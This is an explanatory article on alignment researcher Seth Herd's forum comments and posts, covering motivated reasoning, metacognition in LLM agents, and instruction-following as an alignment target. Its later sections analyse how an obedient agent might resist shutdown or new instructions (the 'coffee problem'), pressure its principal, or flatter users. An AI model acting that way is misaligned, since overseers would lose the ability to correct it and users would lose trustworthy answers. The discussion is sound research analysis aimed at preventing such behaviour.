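# Seth Herd's Comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

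## Who Seth Herd is and how he uses comments

Seth Herd is a former cognitive neuroscientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of giving advanced AI systems goals that fit with humanity's. He publishes essays on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and does much of his arguing in comments on other people's essays. He expects developers to reach human-level AI by building on language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. He thinks they should make the resulting systems follow instructions, and he worries about what happens once many people each control one.

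LessWrong is a group blog with its own subculture. Its members call themselves rationalists and share a founding collection of essays about reasoning well, the Sequences. The lead moderator tells new users that the team tries to keep up a culture uncommon for web forums. One sign of this culture is the standing of comments, which the team advises newcomers to read.

The Alignment Forum is smaller and more technical than LessWrong. A thought generally belongs there if its author would raise it at a research workshop or with a colleague in the lab. According to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, the LessWrong team created the forum and runs both sites on one database. Anything a member posts on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong comments to the Alignment Forum, so a single comment by Herd may appear on both. Readers vote on posts and comments,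 and the votes count toward a reputation score called karma. Herd's LessWrong karma was 10,588 in September 2026.

By his own account, Herd received his PhD in 2006 and worked in computational cognitive neuroscience until the end of 2022, using neural network models of the brain to study vision, memory, planning and decision-making. From 2011 to 2014 he studied the brain basis of cognitive biases on a programme about bias in intelligence analysis, with funding from IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. He describes this work in his May 2026 post *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. He switched to alignment in 2022 and is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a non-profit. He puts humanity's odds of long-term survival at around 50 percent. He would shut down the development of human-level AI if he could, but sees no way to get everyone to stop.

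Several terms recur in Herd's writing. A large language model, or LLM, is a program that learns to predict what comes next in huge quantities of text, which enables it to answer questions and write. It becomes an agent when someone sets it to pursue a goal over many steps, usually with tools and memory. Herd thinks a prompt like "continue pursuing goal X using tools Y as appropriate" is enough to make an agent of a smart enough model. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, often means any AI that matches people at most mental work. Herd uses the term only for systems that pursue goals, reason about themselves and keep learning, which excludes a chatbot that only answers questions. He writes that alignment is tricky because developers train these systems rather than program them, which is "a bit like trying to train a dog to eventually run the world".

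### The comments

Herd's replies from spring 2025 show his habits fairly well, though they cover only one season out of several years. Most are about AI, but others discuss the simulation argument, charity funds and which socks resist odour.

In many of his comments, Herd disputes a forecast. That spring he listened to a three-hour interview with the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who expect AGI to take decades. He granted their points about bottlenecks (robots lag behind, science needs slow experiments, computing power is finite) but denied that they add up to anything like 25 years. To another sceptic, who wanted believers in short timelines to carry the burden of proof, he replied that the arguments are weak on all sides and that people should prepare for every scenario.

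He also responds to questions by linking to his own posts, which don't always answer them. In 2024 a reader asked him how to design an LLM agent free of confirmation bias, and Herd sent two links to his older posts on language-model agents. He later apologised because the links did not answer the question at all. He suggested that motivated reasoning had quite possibly led him to assume that the question was about his favourite topic.

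Herd sometimes leaves what he calls his "generic comment" under other people's posts. In it, he says that work on value alignment is largely a waste of time. One version, from late 2024 or later, includes the sentence "If this take is mistaken, I want to know." He has also asked to be corrected about his fear of many people controlling powerful AI. When a commenter alluded to well-informed critiques in spring 2025, he asked which ones, so that he could take them into account. The requests look sincere, since he says on his Alignment Forum profile that he has not drawn enough careful criticism to know whether his hopes for aligning LLM agents are wishful thinking.

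Herd also gives advice on explaining AI risk to outsiders. In spring 2025 he told another user, "Please don't sound crazy when you talk about AGI risk," because listeners will conclude that the risk is something crazy people believe. This advice is based on a theory of how people form beliefs, which he set out at length a year later.

### Why experts disagree, on his account

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* began as a comment. In 2024 someone on LessWrong asked which flaws in human reasoning do the most damage, and Herd wrote a long answer about motivated reasoning. A reader urged him to expand it into a post, and he did. He notes in a footnote that the post's opening came from that answer.

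Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour beliefs one already holds. Motivated reasoning, one of its causes, is the unconscious tendency to believe what is comfortable or useful. Herd explains motivated reasoning through reward learning. Getting a correct answer feels good, and so does getting an answer that one's friends like, and the brain mixes its predictions of the two. When a thought might end in admitting a mistake, the brain predicts that it will be slightly unpleasant, and attention moves away from the thought before the person has considered it.

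Psychologists usually measure the results one step at a time, and the effects are mostly modest. People rate the quality of evidence that suits their views some 8 to 16 percent higher than that of evidence that doesn't. They remember it perhaps 10 percent better, although some studies find no difference or the reverse. The effect is larger when people choose what to read. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Hart and colleagues put the odds of picking an article that suits one's views over one that doesn't at 1.92. Herd also relies on a 2006 experiment by Taber and Lodge, in which the most committed and knowledgeable participants spent 25 to 50 percent longer on arguments they disliked, mostly to criticize them. He reports that knowledge and intelligence do not usually reduce the bias, since they also make people better at justifying a conclusion.

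His own contribution is the claim that these effects compound. A person chooses a way of framing the question, then selects evidence, weighs it and later remembers some of it, and each step feeds the next. Trusted friends and experts have done the same with their own biases, which adds a second, social round. Herd gives each step a Bayes factor, a number that multiplies the odds on a belief, and multiplies them together. Because the biases do not always push the same way, he then applies a discount of 0.7. (He describes this as multiplying the total by 0.7. His figures actually come from shrinking only the part of the total above 1, which is the more sensible operation.)

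| Kind of thinker | Combined factor | After the discount | A belief that deserves 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful about bias | 1.55 | 1.39 | 58% |
| Careful in selecting evidence | 2.86 | 2.30 | 69% |
| Typical study participant | 9.01 | 6.60 | 86% |
| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 63.50 | 44.70 | 97% |

The second row is his caricature of an average scientist. Herd calls the numbers little better than order-of-magnitude estimates and invites readers to substitute their own. He calls the factors for framing a "pure wild guess", and the social ones come from a rule of thumb that company roughly doubles each bias. If one keeps only the three factors backed by experiments, the typical participant's 50 percent rises to about 66 percent rather than 86. Even that figure depends on the assumption that rating an argument 12 percent higher shifts the odds by 12 percent, which no study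 shows. Some kind of compounding still seems likely, and that is the claim he stands by.

Much of the laboratory evidence also has a rival explanation, which is that people who start from different beliefs can read the same study differently even when their wishes play no part. Herd cites a formal proof by Little (2025) that many experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations. Some can, such as one in which Dawson and colleagues (2002) gave people a logic puzzle that they could solve only by looking for a counterexample. About 15 percent solved it in the ordinary case, compared with about 50 percent when the rule they were testing implied that they might die early. Herd concludes that motivation causes a good fraction of the bias but not all of it, and admits that his background inclines him to think so.

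Herd worries about bias in alignment in particular because bias affects judgment most where facts are scarce. He borrows a test from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who agreed in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuition only where the environment is regular and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but predicting the effects of an AI that nobody has built yet does not.

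His best illustration is a pair of estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith lists six things that must all happen for disaster to follow, multiplies their probabilities and gets about 5 percent, which he later raised to 10. Nate Soares lists conditions that must all hold for things to go well, finds each of them unlikely and puts the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The first framing treats survival as the default and the second treats disaster as the default. Herd says he can make both agree with his own estimate, but only with deliberate effort; if he simply accepted either framing, his estimate would move towards its author's. The example shows how two careful people can each feel sure, but it does not prove that the framings caused the estimates, since a pessimist may well pick a pessimistic framing.

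Deference can make a community's agreement look far stronger than the evidence behind it. If Herd adopts an expert's view and a third person counts both of them as evidence, that person has counted the expert twice. Herd suggests that people state their own view separately from the view they hold after taking everyone else's into account, and that they give probabilities as ranges.

### Objections in the thread

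One commenter was tired of seeing people dismiss the very possibility of confidence, and argued that sometimes a person does understand every side's arguments and can see where the experts went wrong. Herd agreed for narrow questions, but replied that confidence earned on them tends to spread to the larger questions that depend on them. He said that anyone who thinks equally expert opponents are just being foolish should be very suspicious of that thought. The commenter accepted this, but said the suspicion should be large but finite, so that good enough arguments can overcome it. That seems right, and Herd's position needs this limit, because without it his theory would undermine every conclusion in a disputed field, including his own.

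Another reader objected that the goal should be good calibration, which for some people means becoming more confident. Herd guessed that such people are few and asked to hear from anyone who runs calibration exercises. Two readers replied that they had tested as underconfident, one on a short quiz and the other over months of forecasting on the prediction site Metaculus. The Metaculus user also vaguely recalled that about 20 percent of people are underconfident. These reports are anecdotal, but Herd had no data for his guess either, and 20 percent would be more than a few.

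The sharpest dispute was about manners. One of the post's remedies is to "be nice", meaning to try hard not to irritate people, because irritation biases them against whatever one is arguing for. Herd calls good manners "load-bearing for rationality". A critic answered that very bad beliefs cause suffering and death, and that a perfectly civil public debate with a racist or an opponent of vaccines harms bystanders, whose reaction is what matters, by making those ideas look respectable. Herd replied that people greatly overestimate what force can do, and that an opponent who feels attacked keeps rehearsing counterarguments long after the exchange is over. He would say plainly that a belief is bad while staying polite to the person, and would ask for clarification until the weakness of the case shows. He added that someone with better evidence has no reason to turn the matter into an emotional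 fight, because the outcome of such a fight is far more random.

The advice follows fairly directly from the theory. If people turn away from thoughts that feel bad, an insult makes the argument that comes with it harder to think about. There is less evidence for the advice than for the bias. Herd cites a meta-analysis in which a source's credibility explained 6.5 percent of the variation in how people judged its evidence, but credibility is not the same as courtesy. His post also reports that the "backfire effect", in which contrary evidence strengthens a belief, turned out to be rare, so people may tolerate being challenged better than his reply to the critic implies. He conceded in the thread that he had not argued the point adequately and that it deserved its own post.

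He applies the rule to himself. When a commenter wrote that expert estimates of doom run from 1 to 99 percent and that nobody really knows, Herd agreed and said the obvious policy was to slow work on superintelligence if there is any way to do it. He had left that conclusion out of the post for fear of turning readers against the whole subject.

His advice on talking to the public has the same basis. In the spring 2025 replies, he recommends opening with modest claims, such as that AI could be dangerous once it is smarter than people and acts more on its own. A speaker can even say that AGI might escape human control within two and a half years, provided the tone is mild and the claim is clearly presented as only a possibility, since people can feel alarmed without being certain. He thinks arguing over who predicted what is a mistake because it hardens the rival camps. He also wants advocates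 to have their arguments ready before job losses or an AI accident suddenly shift opinion, as COVID did.

Herd's own nontechnical version of the basic argument was that people will probably make "AI entities" smarter than themselves, and if those entities want something different, they will find a way to get it. A reader pointed out that the argument had a gap, because being clever is not the same as having goals. Herd said he had meant the word "entities" to imply goals, and conceded that if this reader had missed the implication, a general audience would be even less likely to notice it.

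## Agents built from language models, and comparisons with the brain

Herd argues that language models will lead to AGI. In Herd's view, they already have strong language skills and broad knowledge, and what they mainly lack is lasting memory and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing doubt and checking an answer). Herd argues that developers can add both without a scientific breakthrough, and that somebody will turn any capable model into an agent, because this only takes a repeated prompt to keep pursuing a goal.

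The last premise met little resistance. Herd wrote in one thread that agents will have more economic value than models that only answer questions, and that even if they didn't, people would build them "just for the hell of it". The commenter he was debating doubted that reinforcement learning (training by reward) automatically produces an agent, but agreed that someone would make one anyway. Agents are now common enough to have their own benchmarks. The premise doesn't imply that the agents will be any good, and Herd has been surprised on that point.

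### Whether the gaps need a breakthrough

Herd names Kaj Sotala and Thane Ruthenis as careful thinkers who doubt that language models will reach AGI any time soon on their present course. He concedes a good deal to people who share this view. In spring 2025 he commented on a post about models' blind spots that pure transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, probably won't reach AGI, and that Ruthenis had made a convincing case for similar gaps. When someone reported that o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, could solve one of the puzzles under discussion by writing and running a search program, Herd agreed with the post's author that learning such tasks one at a time does not answer the larger complaint about how models generalize. He granted to another sceptic that models are weak at judging the quality of their own thoughts and at long step-by-step thinking, and that this will probably slow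 progress somewhat.

He disagrees about what it will take to close the gaps. He thinks agents built on transformers can close them with "just integration and improvement", since the missing abilities already exist in an early form. This is the weakest step in the argument, because an ability can exist in an early form for a long time before anyone finds out how to make it reliable.

Memory is his clearest example. Developers can save notes outside the model and retrieve them when relevant, retrain the model on new material, or manage more cleverly what goes into each prompt. Herd said in spring 2025 that memory "definitely doesn't require a breakthrough", and noted that OpenAI had given ChatGPT memory of all its chats a few days after he posted on the subject. He was surprised how much models could do with so little memory, given that people are almost useless without it.

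Language model agents have found it easier to store information than to learn from it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, had agents play the card game Earthborne Rangers, in which they must take their own notes and draw their own lessons. The agents struggled, even when the researchers gave them an explicit strategy guide. They also explored very little. The researchers sorted the possible decks into 32 rough types, and each model's most-used type made up between 50 and 100 percent of its exploratory games, with no clear trend towards more variety in newer models. Since the guide supplied lessons that the agents had failed to learn for themselves, better memory alone would probably not have been enough. Herd has also become less sure that memory is important. In early 2026 he wrote that human-level AGI might not need it, although even limited continual learning could expand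 a system's abilities in dangerous and unpredictable ways.

Scaffolding, the software around a model that prompts it repeatedly and adds functions such as memory or self-checking, has also done less than he hoped. He admitted in spring 2025 that he was surprised it "didn't make more of a difference faster", and agreed that its effect on general capabilities had been near zero, at least until the search company Perplexity used it well. In another reply he accepted that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning does something similar, and that developers were focusing on that. He misjudged which method developers would use, but his forecast could still be right, because it does not matter much whether they add the missing skills around the model or train them into it.

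### Metacognition and the brain

Herd had long wondered why language models seem so intelligent in some contexts and "wildly incompetent" in others. In a post from early 2026, he argues that metacognition is a major part of the answer. Recalling the answer to three plus negative five is ordinary cognition. Thinking "better double-check that logic before answering" is metacognition, and doing so consistently when it matters is a metacognitive skill. Other examples are making the best case against a conclusion one likes and pausing before changing topics to recall what is still uncertain. With practice these habits become automatic and people stop noticing them, much as an expert skier can't list the separate skills that make up good skiing.

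He suspects that models learn such skills poorly because written text contains so little evidence of them. Every sentence demonstrates grammar, but text shows less of the writer's reasoning, and even less of how the writer managed that reasoning. Reinforcement learning could make up for this, but Herd thinks it may do more to select skills the model already has than to build new ones. A commenter replied that this impression comes from earlier models, which had fairly little reasoning training, and that metacognitive skills should improve with enough of it. Herd's post allows for that possibility.

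He explains what is missing by comparing it with two parts of the brain. The first is the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Dopamine signals there track whether things turn out better or worse than predicted, and over time the brain learns which actions tend to end badly. When such an action comes up again, a circuit called the indirect pathway holds it back, which gives the brain time to try something else. Herd thinks the same system learns to stop thoughts as well as movements, and that this is how people learn to stop and think at the right moments.

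A commenter noticed that reasoning models keep writing things like "But wait!" where a person might not even say the words silently. The commenter thought this was because a model has to write a decision down to refer back to it later. Herd agreed and said that "wait" seems to play the role of the basal ganglia's stop mechanism. The comparison works well for the interruption itself, and training by reward probably shapes when it happens in both cases. But Herd finds that, after the interruption, models are bad at combining the two lines of thought and too prone to accept the second, even when it is worse. A model can therefore learn to write "wait" at sensible moments without benefiting much from the pause.

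The second comparison is with the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that signals errors and conflict, such as when two responses compete. Herd, whose 2003 master's thesis touched on these signals, thinks they work much like a classifier (a simple program that learns to sort inputs into categories) that takes the activity of the rest of the brain as input. Zhang and colleagues built something similar for language models in 2025, training classifiers on the internal states of reasoning models and finding signals that correlate with whether an answer is correct. A separate controller could use these signals to stop a model's reasoning early without reducing its accuracy.

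The signals did not carry over very well from one topic to another. Herd notes that people's ability to judge their own thinking also seems to vary with their expertise. A larger difference from the brain is that the researchers in Zhang's experiment added the classifier and the controller, while the brain has both built in. The experiment shows that a model contains information about its own errors, but not that the model acts on that information. Herd draws the same distinction and finds it encouraging, since a signal that models have but don't fully use should be an easy source of improvement. He also cites AbstentionBench, a test in which reasoning models were often worse than ordinary ones at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Some expressed doubt while reasoning, then gave a confident answer.

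These comparisons are useful mainly as a source of ideas. Herd says that the details of the brain mechanisms are not terribly relevant, and that nobody knows how many metacognitive skills people have or how much they matter. One reader argued that the harm from lacking these skills must depend heavily on the task, since the reader already had what amounted to a mildly superintelligent maths assistant with almost no self-awareness.

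### A direct comparison of people and models

Herd knew of only one study that explicitly compared metacognition in people and reasoning models, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* by Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025). They listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, five of them metacognitive. They gathered 192,000 reasoning traces (the text a model writes while it works on a problem) from 18 models and used GPT-4.1 to mark where each element appeared. For comparison, 18 people solved a small subset of the problems while thinking aloud, which produced 54 human traces.

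Self-awareness, meaning here the assessment of what one knows and can do, appeared in 49 percent of the human traces and 19 percent of the models'. On loosely structured problems such as dilemmas, models defaulted to working forward one step at a time, although successful traces used a wider range of methods. Models also tended to recheck claims. Herd concluded that people have better strategies for organizing their thoughts and finding their errors, and use them more.

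The 54 traces were limited evidence for that conclusion, and the researchers meant them as illustrations, not as a human benchmark. The most striking number also concerns self-awareness, which Herd told a reader makes up perhaps 1 to 10 percent of metacognition.

A later revision of the paper uses a much larger human sample and finds a smaller difference. It compares 1,346 human traces with 450 from 15 models, all on the same 30 problems. The table gives average scores for the five metacognitive elements, adjusted for trace length, where 0 means absent and 2 means clearly present.

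| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Awareness of context | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Choosing a strategy | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Managing goals | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Evaluating progress | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Models score higher than people on three of the five. People leave well-practised steps unsaid when they think aloud, which may lower their scores. But the larger sample does not support Herd's statement that people spend much more time thinking strategically about their thinking.

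A narrower version of his claim still holds. As problems became less structured, people managed their goals more and showed more self-awareness, while models did less of both. Models also devoted 71 percent less of their reasoning to verifying individual steps when they got the answer wrong than when they got it right. People, by contrast, spent 25 percent of their reasoning on metacognition when they were wrong and 17 percent when they were right, partly because people in difficulty tend to remark that they are bad at this kind of problem. The amount of metacognition is therefore a poor measure of skill. Whether it comes at the right time and changes what the reasoner does next matters more, which is close to Herd's own definition.

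Kargupta and colleagues also tested a remedy. For each type of problem, they identified how successful traces were organized, wrote instructions based on that pattern and added them to the prompt. In the 2025 version, the largest improvement was 72 percent, for one model on dilemmas. The average gain across 15 models was about 2 percent, and six of the models got worse overall. That average excludes design problems, on which every model's accuracy fell to zero. Herd reported that the method backfired almost as often as it helped. He also pointed out that the researchers had not tried it on DeepSeek-R1, their strongest model, so it was unclear whether better models would benefit more.

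The revision suggests that they do. Accuracy rose from 59.0 to 64.3 percent in the most capable third of the models, hardly changed in the middle third, and fell 3.6 points in the weakest third. This supports Herd's view that capable models have useful skills they don't use on their own, though a five-point gain doesn't show that these skills are what models lack to reach human-level intelligence. Training may work better than instructions. Herd cites Double-Checker, which found that reasoning models tend to repeat the same error when they review their work, and that a modest amount of practice at criticism produced large gains on hard mathematics.

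### Flattery and first attempts

Herd cares about this partly because of alignment research. Developers plan to use AI to help solve the alignment problem, and he fears that the AI will produce "slop", meaning work that looks convincing but is wrong. He thinks this could be a more likely path to disaster than an AI that schemes against its makers. Better metacognition would help models catch more of these errors, and might also let them notice when they are about to do something that most of their training and instructions forbid. But it would also speed up progress towards dangerous systems and make a badly aligned AI more competent. Herd thinks the benefits probably outweigh the risks but says he can't be sure.

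A commenter objected that much slop comes instead from training, which rewards models for responses that people like and so often rewards slop in conversation. Improving only a model's metacognition might make its code much better, because code is easier to check, but its conversation only slightly better. Herd called this an excellent point. He conceded that the cause of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, would remain however good a model became at finding the right answer, and that the gains might be confined to coding. But he expected commercial pressure to help, since a company that uses AI to replace workers needs correct answers more than flattery. He also thinks much of metacognition is general-purpose, though he acknowledged that the error signals in the studies he reviewed were only somewhat general.

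The objection weakens Herd's case for alignment more than his forecast about AGI. Questions about how hard alignment is have no known answers to check against, which makes them more like conversation than code. They are also the questions Herd most wants help with.

More recent models still show some of the faults he describes. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say they judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models had also failed to meet the employee standard on any task. On research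 tasks, the newer models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

Herd's theory predicts this reliance on a first attempt in a reasoner that doesn't check whether its work is good enough. The sceptics' account explains the result about as well, because a model that can't tell good work from bad would gain little from checking. Herd counts such judgement as part of the same gap, so the finding doesn't show whether closing the gap needs a breakthrough. However, models have improved quickly without one. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in November, 17 points more than its predecessor a month earlier.

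### Whether training can keep an agent's subgoals in check

Because Herd reasons from current models to future ones, he could be accused of projecting today's chatbots onto AGI, and he accepts part of this criticism. In a post about how people confuse different alignment targets, he discusses a fictional dialogue between an optimist, who is reassured by how well language models follow directions, and a pessimist, who replies that a real AGI will have goals of its own. Herd agrees with the pessimist about what AGI will be like. He says that today's models lack flexible goals and do not keep learning, and that a system that had flexible goals and kept learning might come to put other goals ahead of its instructions. He still thinks it is good news that models roughly understand what people mean, because developers could use that understanding to define an agent's goal. Herd therefore does not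 ignore the difference between chatbots and AGI, but he does assume that developers will build AGI around a language model.

Commenters under the same post discussed at length what such an agent would want. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to stay switched on and to gain resources, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. One commenter argued that people overestimate this danger because they generalize from humans. Evolution gave humans extremely sparse feedback, in effect only whether they left descendants, so they were free to develop all sorts of subgoals. AI developers can give feedback thousands or millions of times more often, so they can limit an agent's subgoals.

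Herd replied that dangerous subgoals can appear without anyone rewarding them, since "it's just what beings with goals do". He wrote that it would be very hard to keep a system smart enough to solve complex tasks from working out useful new subgoals. He also believed that flexible problem-solving will prove far more efficient than training a system in each useful ability, but admitted that he had no good argument for this.

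The two came closer to agreeing when Herd distinguished two ways to build an agent. In the first, scaffolding gives a language model its goal in a prompt and checks its work, so that good behaviour outweighs the occasional mistake. Herd was fairly comfortable with this approach. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning to train the model to achieve goals over many steps. This made him much more uneasy, and it disturbed him that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had described the path to AGI as the language model Gemini combined with AlphaZero, a system that taught itself board games. Herd acknowledged in spring 2025 that developers had since put most of their effort into reinforcement learning.

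He also asked where dense feedback would come from. Another AI could score every step, but its scores would be noisy, and an agent trained on them might end up with a goal such as succeeding at as many tasks as possible. The commenter proposed synthetic data, meaning training examples written to show an AI behaving well even when the people around it behave badly. Developers would use them early, before the model could learn to deceive. Herd called this a solid suggestion and added it to his list of likely methods, though he thought it would take more effort than others. The commenter answered that developers will need huge amounts of synthetic data anyway to make models more capable, and Herd agreed that mixing in some alignment might take very little extra effort. He said the discussion was useful for a draft post on how developers will try to align AGI.

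Neither of them showed that dense feedback would keep subgoals in check. Good examples from early training might not determine how an agent behaves if it keeps learning, as the agents Herd worries about would. He made a similar point when the commenter suggested erasing dangerous knowledge from models to prevent misuse. Herd said an AGI that can reason and learn would soon rediscover whatever its makers had left out, and the commenter agreed that erasure could only be a stopgap.

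## Instruction-following as the goal given to AI

Writers on alignment distinguish the goal an AI is given, which they call the alignment target, from the technique for giving it that goal. Herd thinks the first AGIs should follow instructions, and that developers will probably build them that way whether or not it is wise.

### The possible targets

Value alignment means giving an AI values close enough to humanity's that people can trust it to act on its own. Personal intent alignment is Herd's term for making an AI do what a particular person or small group currently wants. He usually means one form of it, instruction-following, in which the AI's main goal is to follow its principal's instructions as intended. The principal is the person or group whose instructions count. "Do what I mean and check" is instruction-following in which the AI confirms its reading of an instruction before taking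 important actions.

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd (2024) compares an instruction-following AI to a good employee. When the boss first asks for a report, the employee confirms which report is wanted, where the information will come from and when it will be ready. If the boss wants higher sales of one product, the employee doesn't get them by taking customers from another product. The employee also asks before arranging a holiday for the boss, even when certain that the boss wants one. A value-aligned AI might arrange the holiday without asking, and might refuse to sell the product at all if the sales would do more harm than good.

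Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The good employee has something like it. When asked to open a European division, this employee shows the boss a plan before spending the whole budget, and keeps the phone on so that the boss can interrupt. Researchers define the word differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, used it to mean that an agent with goals of its own still lets people stop or modify it. Herd agrees with him that such an agent would be hard to build, because being stopped interferes with almost any goal. Paul Christiano and Max Harms, two other alignment researchers, use the word for roughly what Herd calls personal intent alignment. An agent of that kind has no ultimate goal besides obedience that a stop order could interfere with, so Herd hoped that making an AI obedient would also make it corrigible.

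Herd notes that the comparison with employees fails in one way, because employees follow instructions to get paid and earn respect, whereas the AGI would have no deeper reason to follow them. No human is like this, but he sees nothing incoherent in an agent whose goal is a pointer to someone else's goals.

### Easier, and likelier

Herd says instruction-following is easier to achieve than value alignment, because working out what one person meant by a request is simpler than working out what all of humanity wants for all time. In 2024 he estimated that language models already understood what people meant more than 90 percent of the time. He also says the principal can improve on a rough start by ordering the AI to explain its goals honestly or to shut down for repairs. Both claims assume a slow takeoff, meaning a rise from human-level AI to superintelligence gradual enough for people to intervene.

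Herd also says developers are more likely to choose instruction-following. The people in charge of AGI projects would rather keep control, and they prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. Customers want an AI that does what they ask, as Matthew Barnett argued in the comments.

Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a company might choose obedience because it sells, even if value alignment were safer. Herd also doesn't recommend building such an AI soon, since he thinks a pause would probably be wiser. We can already partly test his forecast against developers' published rules, but nobody can properly test the claim about ease until someone builds an AGI.

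### Objections and replies

An early challenge came in a thread on the shutdown problem, the problem of getting a capable AI to let people switch it off. A commenter agreed that developers would probably train the first AGIs to follow instructions, but pointed out that understanding instructions is not the same as wanting to follow them. The commenter thought the hard part was making obedience the AI's ultimate goal. Herd agreed that this was hard, though he thought it "quite do-able" in some designs. He replied that people often list specifying the goal as a separate point of failure, so a goal that is simpler to specify is still progress. That is fair, but much of the problem remains whichever goal developers choose.

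Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AGI, doubted that an honest AI would make its owners wiser. Some answers can't be checked quickly, such as whether an alignment method will still work on a superintelligence. On these questions, an AI could tell people what they want to hear, perhaps while believing it was telling the truth. People who don't much want unwelcome answers won't get them just by ordering the AI to be truthful. Byrnes expected that defending the world against out-of-control AGIs would take drastic and unpopular measures, so he put more hope than Herd did in AGIs with good values that would act without asking permission.

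Herd replied that Byrnes seemed to have mass deployment in mind. He said the people controlling the first AGIs would be smarter and less impulsive than average, though "whether that's good enough, who knows". He would far prefer an AGI with good values, but asked who would launch one rather than an AGI they controlled. His later essay on bias weakens his point about intelligence, since he reports there that intelligence does not usually reduce motivated reasoning. By June 2026, in *My research agenda and work*, he was warning that advanced AI could help people convince themselves that a bad alignment plan will work.

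Another reader told Herd that his plan looked much like one Yudkowsky had already described. Yudkowsky's "task AGI" would carry out a series of human orders, each of limited scope, and he had suggested that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Herd hadn't seen the plan and said it overlapped with his own more than any other work he knew. He wondered why Yudkowsky no longer backed it, given how well language models now understand what people mean. He guessed that Yudkowsky expects training by reward to get the goal slightly wrong and people in a race to make fatal mistakes. Herd shared the second fear. When someone doubted that the plans were the same, Herd agreed that they differed, because Yudkowsky had said little about questioning the AGI as it grows smarter. Herd thought this was because Yudkowsky expected a faster takeoff.

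Readers also compared the plan with Harms's proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. One reader thought Herd's version was slightly less likely to cause harm but worse in an emergency. If a hostile AI attacked too fast for the principal to give orders, Harms's agent would guess what the principal wanted, while Herd's would wait. Herd slightly preferred his own version at first. In 2025 he wrote that Harms's was probably the better target "if we got to choose", but that developers were unlikely to switch to it. He now calls instruction-following "a sort of poor man's corrigibility".

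Another commenter questioned whether the AI had to obey only a few people. They argued that if it can weigh one person's conflicting wishes against each other, it can do the same for everyone's, and that an imperfect weighting would cause arguments but probably not disaster. Herd answered that humanity has no shared short-term intent on most matters, and that the first AGIs probably won't be clever enough to deduce one. He added that a person can tell a faulty AI to shut down, but humanity as a whole never gives such a specific order. The commenter agreed that standing orders might be useful at first. Such orders would address much of Herd's point about shutdown, provided that people can agree on who gives them.

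In a comment on Herd's later post about how people confuse alignment targets, a reader objected that he had drawn a sharp line through a continuum. The reader argued that an obedient AI becomes safer and more useful as it gains common sense about what its principal means, and that with enough of it, the AI ends up serving the principal's deepest values. Another reader made a similar argument in 2025, and Herd agreed that he should have stressed the continuum more. He still thought the obedient end was more forgiving of mistakes, because the principal can explain further and the AI can ask. A third participant doubted that the values at the other end are well defined. An AI serving someone who keeps failing to quit smoking would have to decide whether that person really wants to stop or really wants to smoke.

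A critic went further in October 2025, arguing that people's intentions are so muddled that an AI must either work out their deeper values or eventually get them badly wrong. Herd conceded that aligning an AI with long-term intentions is "pretty much incoherent", since people have few of them, but said he meant short-term instructions. The critic then asked what the AI should do if a rogue programmer hijacks the channel that carries its orders. To resist, it would need some idea of what its real principals want apart from the orders it receives. Herd's distinction is therefore one of degree, but it still matters in practice, because an AI near the obedient end asks when it is unsure and stops when its principal tells it to.

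Others complained that Herd was answering the wrong question. In a discussion of which future an AGI should aim for, he said that developers would choose obedience anyway, and one participant replied that his forecast left open what ought to happen instead. Herd agreed that instruction-following was "deeply worrying" as a target, but wrote, "Wishing it otherwise won't make it so." His forecast is a good reason to study how obedient AI could fail, but it doesn't show that obedience is the right choice. Anthropic's later decisions also suggest that the choice was less settled than he assumed.

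### The coffee problem

Herd had hoped that an obedient AI would stop when told to. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025) explains why it might not. Developers train models to carry out the last instruction they received. Suppose a very capable agent's top priority is to fetch its principal a cup of coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone shuts it down, and it won't if someone gives it a different goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent both, so the training that makes it obedient also makes it resist correction.

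His first fix is to make the next instruction matter more than the current one. Every order would begin by telling the agent that its main goal is to accept future commands and that fetching the coffee comes second. The agent would then welcome a change of plan, but it would have a new reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is switched off can't follow the next instruction.

So he adds another layer and ranks the standing instructions:

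1. Shut down if the principal says so, and perhaps also if the principal is missing or would probably want it.
2. Stay open to future instructions.
3. Carry out the last instruction received.

Herd says this ranked list of goals feels "uncomfortably like a clumsy hack", but he thinks developers might well try it, since language models already rank several goals fairly well. The list specifies what the agent should do once a shutdown order arrives. It gives the agent less reason to make sure the order can arrive, because the agent can't disobey an order it never receives. Staying open to instructions should help, but only if the agent counts a shutdown order as an instruction. Herd also sees a risk that the agent will pressure its principal into giving convenient orders, and he suggests further instructions to prevent that.

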